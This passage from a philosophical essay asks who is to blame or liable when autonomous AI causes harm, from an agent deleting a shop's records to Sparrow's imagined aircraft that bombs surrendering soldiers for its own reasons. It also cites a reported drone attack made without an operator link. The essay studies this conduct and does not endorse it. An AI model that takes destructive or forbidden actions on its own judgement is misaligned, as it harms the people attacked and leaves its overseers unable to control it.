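| A family's only photographs | The same | The software company or the developer, if the agent was defective and the defect was discoverable | Nobody |
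| Customer records at 30,000 shops | The same | Nobody | The developer, if deleted data counts as property |

In most of the cases where nobody pays, the agent's autonomy isn't the reason. The EU directive also wouldn't compensate the shop if a bug in an ordinary accounting program deleted the same records. The agent's unpredictability could decide the result in California if no reasonable precaution would have prevented the deletion, and in Europe if science could not have discovered the defect.

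The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) proposes a second bill, which would bring frontier models under the states' existing product liability laws. It would help people injured in accidents too small to count as catastrophes. The shop would probably gain little, because American strict product liability doesn't normally cover lost business. Its best protection is a contract in which the software company promises to pay for deleted data, but a shop with four employees rarely has the bargaining power to demand one.

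## An autonomous weapon that kills unlawfully: who is to blame

The families of people unlawfully killed by an autonomous weapon may want to see someone on trial, whereas a shop that loses its customer records mainly wants compensation.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines a military aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI system, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The system does this for reasons, not because of a targeting error or confusion about its orders. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when an AI system does it.

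Some weapons may already act without human supervision, although the one in this example is imaginary. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (Lauwaert and Oimann, 2025) cites a UN panel's report that a Kargu-2 drone may have hunted down and attacked retreating soldiers in Libya without a data link to its operator.

Strict liability could make the army compensate the victims' families, however careful it had been. But Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, point out that a legal duty to pay for every failure does not imply that anyone is to blame, so strict liability would leave Sparrow's question unanswered.

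Sparrow thinks armies may use such weapons only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths they cause, because a war is just only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats its enemies like vermin, and that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The laws of war would also deter very little if there was nobody to prosecute. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which no one is responsible, but he objects to a weapon that typically causes such deaths.

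### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow argues that blaming the programmers is fair only if they were negligent, and they may not have been. If the manufacturer warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. A system that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Matthias makes a similar argument, but Sparrow also compares the programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

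The commander seems a better candidate. If an artillery shell lands off target, the officer who ordered the shot is responsible, and Sparrow accepts that the same would be true of an autonomous weapon that was merely unpredictable. He also says that "mere randomness" does not make a machine autonomous, so his argument would not excuse a commander just because the weapon chose its targets partly at random. It excuses the commander only when the weapon chooses targets for reasons of its own. Orders then influence its choices but do not determine them, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame an officer for choices he did not control.

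The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that punishment has to make a wrongdoer suffer in a way that other people can take seriously, and that taking away one of the aircraft's activities, such as playing chess online, would not satisfy grieving relatives. A machine that could really suffer would be a kind of person, so its death would matter as much as a human soldier's, and there would be little point in sending it to war to spare human soldiers.

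Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but understand too little to deserve punishment. He concludes that using the weapons is unfair either to the victims, because no one is responsible for their deaths, or to the officer who takes the blame.

Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) makes a weaker version of the argument. It claims that no single person can be responsible for an autonomous weapon's crimes because developers, operators and the machine all share in its decisions. But if several people contributed to a death, several people may be to blame. Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster, where some people were clearly responsible even though it was hard to tell how much responsibility each had. *Responsibility in Machine-Age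 Warfare* (2026), a chapter from an American defence studies centre, attributes any gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". If that is right, the people who made the choice are to blame. Sparrow's example is harder to answer because everyone involved may have done their job properly.

### The commander who knowingly takes a risk

Lauwaert and Oimann reply to Sparrow that a person can be responsible for something she could not control at the time. Suppose a woman with epilepsy drives even though she knows she may have a seizure at the wheel. She has one and badly injures a cyclist. She could not steer during the seizure, but she chose to take the risk. They argue that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon is in the same position. He cannot predict which attack will go wrong, but he knows, or ought to know, that the weapon may kill people it should not.

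Simpson and Müller reach a similar conclusion about child soldiers. Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants in the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted and armed children in central Africa, are responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to give a weapon to someone who lacks the skill or moral judgement to use it. Simpson and Müller accept that a gap can exist in other cases. The parents of the two ten-year-old boys who murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993 had not armed their sons and sent them out to fight, and if they could not have foreseen the murder, it is an example of such a gap.

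This reply gives good grounds for blaming reckless commanders. The example of the driver with epilepsy proves less than it seems to, though, because she deserves blame for taking a much higher risk than she should have, not just for knowing about the danger. Every driver knows that she might hit a cyclist, and if that knowledge were enough to deserve blame, someone would be to blame for almost every road accident. If medication had made a seizure extremely unlikely and her doctor had cleared her to drive, few people would blame the driver with epilepsy for the same collision. The legal test of recklessness also requires an unjustified risk.

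#### Military dogs and their handlers

Armies already use animals that nobody can fully predict. *The Robot Dogs of War* (Baker, 2021) compares autonomous weapons to military working dogs and to mercenaries. The mercenary comparison is less useful here because a court can put a mercenary on trial.

*What is meant by "an accountability gap"?*, a training card for British defence projects, develops Baker's comparison with dogs. If a combat dog "goes rogue" and causes undue harm, its owner or handler is accountable, and investigators may also question its trainer or breeder. The army may kill the dog to protect the public, but not as a punishment. Someone who looks after a neighbour's dog is accountable in the same way, but shares that accountability with a neighbour who forgot to mention that the dog dislikes postmen.

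The card states that there are "no circumstances" in which accountability for such dogs is a problem. That is plausible if accountability means having to explain what happened and accept some consequences, but not if it means deserving blame. Marjorie Knoller was to blame for Diane Whipple's death because she had received many warnings about her dogs. But a handler whose well-trained dog has always obeyed may have done nothing wrong if it then bites a prisoner.

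A handler can also usually see the dog and call it off, but the commander of Sparrow's aircraft may be hundreds of miles away, and the enemy will try to jam the radio link. The card suggests limiting a weapon to a fixed area, like a dog in a walled yard, or restricting it more tightly when conditions change. A commander who could have imposed such limits but did not would be easier to blame.

#### When the risk was reasonable

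Simpson and Müller think a death can occur without anyone being to blame, even when people built and used the machine that caused it. They start with a bridge that collapses after the kind of rainfall that comes once in 300 years. If making it strong enough to survive would have wasted money that was needed elsewhere, no one is at fault. Similarly, a company may be justified in selling a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, although it may owe those patients compensation.

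"Just War and Robots' Killings" uses the term "tolerance level" for the degree of reliability that an autonomous weapon must meet. The weapon must put non-combatants at less risk than an army of humans would, and that risk must be as low as is technically feasible. Officials are to blame if they fail to regulate the weapons, engineers if they build one below the standard, and soldiers if they use one outside its limits. If they all fulfill these duties and the weapon still kills a civilian, the paper concludes that nobody is to blame.

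One objection is that these weapons protect one side's soldiers by endangering the other side's civilians, who never agreed to the risk. Simpson and Müller answer with an example that builds on one by the philosopher James Lenman. In it, each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, and a government can reduce the danger in different ways.

| Policy | Each person's risk | Expected deaths | Worse off than before |
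|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 | 40 | Nobody |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million | 20 | Nobody |
| Shift the risk | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 | 1 million people |
| Protect half completely | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 | Nobody |

Shifting the risk saves more lives than halving it for everyone, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die for the sake of the others. Protecting half the population completely is also unequal, but it leaves everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons could be like this last policy if they removed the danger to one side's soldiers and also reduced it for enemy civilians. Experts disagree about whether real weapons would do this.

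An average could hide the problem in Sparrow's example. A weapon might be safer for civilians but more dangerous for soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it is bad at recognising a white flag. Those soldiers would be like the million people whose risk went up. An army that measured only the overall number of wrongful deaths would miss this, so it should also test how often the weapon attacks people who are trying to surrender.

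### Accepting blame in advance

A careful commander who does not deserve blame might still agree to accept it. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior officer or politician should agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever their side's autonomous weapons do. Anyone who refused could not hold the post. Champagne and Tonkens compared this to a patient consenting to an operation and its risks, and to an employee taking on the duties of a new job.

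Maximilian Kiener, another philosopher, objects that blame has to fit what a person has done. If the commander was careless, she deserves blame whether or not she agreed to accept it. Otherwise, her agreement cannot make her deserve it, just as signing a confession does not make an innocent person guilty.

A state could still punish her, since some criminal offences do not require fault. But Kiener points out that these are usually minor regulatory offences with little stigma, and few crimes carry more stigma than killing people who have surrendered. Letting her decide each time whether to accept punishment would be fairer, but she could refuse, and the gap would remain.

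Kiener is right about blame, but the proposal may still be useful because an officer who has to sign for a weapon has a strong incentive to ask how it behaves when people surrender. If she signs without asking, she is at fault and deserves blame for that, even without any special agreement.

Kiener proposes instead that people can make themselves answerable, much as they take on an obligation by making a promise. Someone who helped build or use the weapon could declare herself answerable before or after the attack. She would then owe the victims' families an explanation, perhaps an apology, and an effort to prevent another attack. Only people who were involved could do this, because an apology from a stranger would mean little and might be insulting. An army could fairly make accepting answerability a condition of command, since having to explain oneself is a much lighter burden than prison.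 Without that requirement, the families would depend on someone volunteering.

### Answerable without being at fault

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that some people are answerable whether or not they volunteer to be. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if she was not at fault. He calls this strict moral answerability.

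Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver does not deserve blame, but it would be appalling if he told the parents that the death was just bad luck and had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what he did and an assurance that he was careful. Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argued that a reason does not disappear when we fail to do what it requires. A father who fails to take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver had a reason to avoid hitting anyone, and now that he has hit a child, the next best thing is to answer to the parents.

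Many people may meet these conditions in a case involving AI. Kiener imagines a self-driving car that crashes because Carol's software mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up, while the tyres that Dan chose to save fuel grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. He thinks both Carol and Dan are answerable, along with any testers, regulators and designers who contributed. So there is an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. This is a problem too, because it is impractical to demand an answer from everyone and unfair to pick a few people arbitrarily.

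This problem should be easier to solve in an army than in a supply chain, because a chain of command already determines who reports to whom. The choice of who answers for an unlawful killing also becomes less arbitrary when a commander volunteers, which is a practical use of Kiener's earlier idea.

This would tell the families in Sparrow's example who was responsible for using the aircraft and why that person thought it right to send it. They might not learn why it attacked that column, because the commander may be able to explain only her own reasons. Sparrow thinks the families are owed the reasons for the deaths, so this would only partly satisfy him. A family whose son died when a shell went off course would be in much the same position.

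Some critics will say that blame is still missing. Kiener replies that once a fair system of answerability exists, they have to explain why anyone would still need blame. He allows blame whenever an inquiry finds fault, so his claim applies only when nobody was at fault, and blaming someone in those cases would be unjust anyway. As a general claim, it would be too optimistic. If an officer had deliberately sent the aircraft to kill prisoners, their families would hardly accept an explanation in place of a trial.

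### No gap, or a gap that does not matter

Some philosophers reject Sparrow and Matthias's worry about a responsibility gap. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), names Daniel Tigard as denying that the gap exists. Peter Königs accepts that gaps may arise but sees little reason to worry about them. He says that a manufacturer, programmer or operator who was careless or malicious is clearly to blame, however autonomous the machine was, so a gap can exist only when nobody was careless or malicious.

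Champagne replies that this position contradicts itself. Someone who says that a calamity was not bad for anyone has misunderstood the word "calamity", and he thinks someone who says that a responsibility gap is not a problem has misunderstood that term too. As Champagne reports, Königs had already answered that if a gap is a problem by definition, then there are no gaps. The argument therefore achieves little, because the two would still disagree about whether the lack of a culprit is bad.

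Champagne's more substantial objection is that nobody can take precautions against a truly autonomous machine. Once it can make its own decisions, he says, it no longer matters how good its makers were, and blaming the company makes no sense. But developers can make their models misbehave less often, as they did between two versions of Claude Mythos. Champagne could answer that those models are not autonomous in his sense, which involves something like free will. He also says that no one has built such a robot yet, so his objection does not excuse the makers of today's weapons.

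Lauwaert and Oimann think that a responsibility gap can exist if the harm was unforeseeable, but that it may not matter much. One purpose of holding people responsible is to prevent a recurrence, and a programmer may achieve this by repairing the machine, without anyone being punished. Another is to affirm the victim's dignity, which a funeral can also do.

The point about repairs is only partly convincing, because an army that expects no consequences has less reason to pay for repairs. The funeral is a poor substitute, because the dead soldier's own side will presumably hold one anyway, while his family may want the army that killed him to admit that his death should not have happened. A public apology from that army would be much better.

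### The desire to punish someone

*A night that never grows dark for the lightning* summarises the philosopher John Danaher's argument that people will not be so easily satisfied. People naturally look for a guilty person to punish when they suffer harm, and many moral philosophers think they are right to do so. As robots become more common and more autonomous, they will cause more harm, but neither they nor their makers are likely to deserve punishment. People will therefore want retribution but find no suitable target, which Danaher calls a retribution gap.

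This prediction is plausible, and the outcome would be a problem even if no one deserved blame. An angry public might demand that a court convict the nearest officer. Convicting the officer would repeat the injustice of Elish's moral crumple zone, except that there might be no guilty person further up the chain. But the desire to punish is not evidence that anyone deserves punishment. If the inquiry finds no fault, the right response is to explain that to the public, even if people find it unsatisfying.

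Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that both sides have treated several problems as one. The table lists the four gaps they distinguish and applies each to the bombing.

| Gap | What is missing | How it might arise in the bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nobody could have predicted or prevented the attack |
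| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | The operator cannot explain why the aircraft chose that column |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | The ministry relies on a contractor's secret software |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and act on it | The engineers measured accuracy but never thought about surrender |

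Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that a culpability gap would weaken people's incentive to be careful and leave victims without compensation. Strict liability could provide that compensation, and according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, Danaher later treated compensation as a separate gap.

When the last gap in the table exists, the first often does not. Engineers who build a weapon without considering what it will do to people who surrender have neglected an obvious duty, so they are probably to blame if it harms those people. Similarly, a ministry that buys software it can never explain has made a choice that voters can criticise. Both problems are serious, but neither means that no one is to blame.

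### A careful commander and a terrible outcome

Suppose an army fighting in self-defence tests a new autonomous aircraft. Human crews wrongly attack about 10 in every 10,000 groups that try to surrender, but the aircraft attacks only one. The commander keeps it away from towns and has an officer watch each attack, ready to stop it. One day it bombs a surrendering column, too quickly for the officer to react. An inquiry finds no ignored warning, and nobody can suggest a reasonable precaution the army should have added.

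The philosopher Huzeyfe Demirtas, whom Champagne quotes, thinks such a case is no different from an ordinary accident. He compares it to a soldier who takes every reasonable precaution, shoots an arrow into a war zone and kills someone by accident. Champagne objects that the arrow does not decide anything, whereas an autonomous machine can kill the wrong people without any malfunction, because it was built to choose and has chosen badly. He compares the machine to a revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit* whose bullets are cartoon cowboys that can fly in any direction they like.

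We might not blame a police officer whose bullet chose a different target after it was fired, but we would certainly want to know who had given the police such a gun. The bullet's ability to choose makes it more important to ask whether anyone should have used it. In the commander's case, the tests were good grounds for using the weapon.

The kind of choice the aircraft makes also matters. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* explains the legal scholar Neha Jain's idea of strong autonomy, which a robot has if it can act for its own internal reasons and in light of its own experience, much as a human does. Other writers reject this comparison with humans.

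If the aircraft has no such autonomy, its apparent decision is the result of a calculation. In a note, Sparrow accepts that his weapon's "reasons" might be only the results of calculations, and that its makers might have programmed it with goals such as preserving their own side's forces or damaging enemy morale. An aircraft that bombs prisoners because guarding them would take too many resources would then be pursuing a goal that people gave it. Those people would have to explain why they had not made the ban on attacking prisoners override that goal. Sparrow's example may therefore be a case of negligence.

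If the aircraft does have values of its own, giving it bombs is more like arming a child, and the army needs very good evidence that it can be trusted, which the tests might provide. But passing the tests does not make the aircraft responsible for anything, whereas a learner who passes a driving test becomes responsible for her own driving. Sparrow is right that this is an important difference between the aircraft and a human pilot, but in this respect the aircraft is no different from an arrow.

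If the commander and everyone else acted properly, the machine's apparent choice does not make any of them guilty. The commander still has to answer to the families, and her army should compensate them. People would feel that a guilty person was missing, perhaps because the bombing, unlike a death from a stray arrow, looks like murder, which requires a murderer.

Sparrow might reply that the families have lost something important, because they could have demanded a trial if a human crew had dropped the bombs. That is true, but over 10,000 surrenders, human crews would have made about ten such attacks and the aircraft about one. A soldier about to surrender would presumably rather face the aircraft, even though nobody could be put on trial if it killed him.

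The commander's excuse may not last long. Suppose investigators find that smoke hid the white flag. The army can then stop using the aircraft in smoke. If the commander sends it into smoke the following week without a very good reason, and it bombs another surrendering column, she will be to blame.
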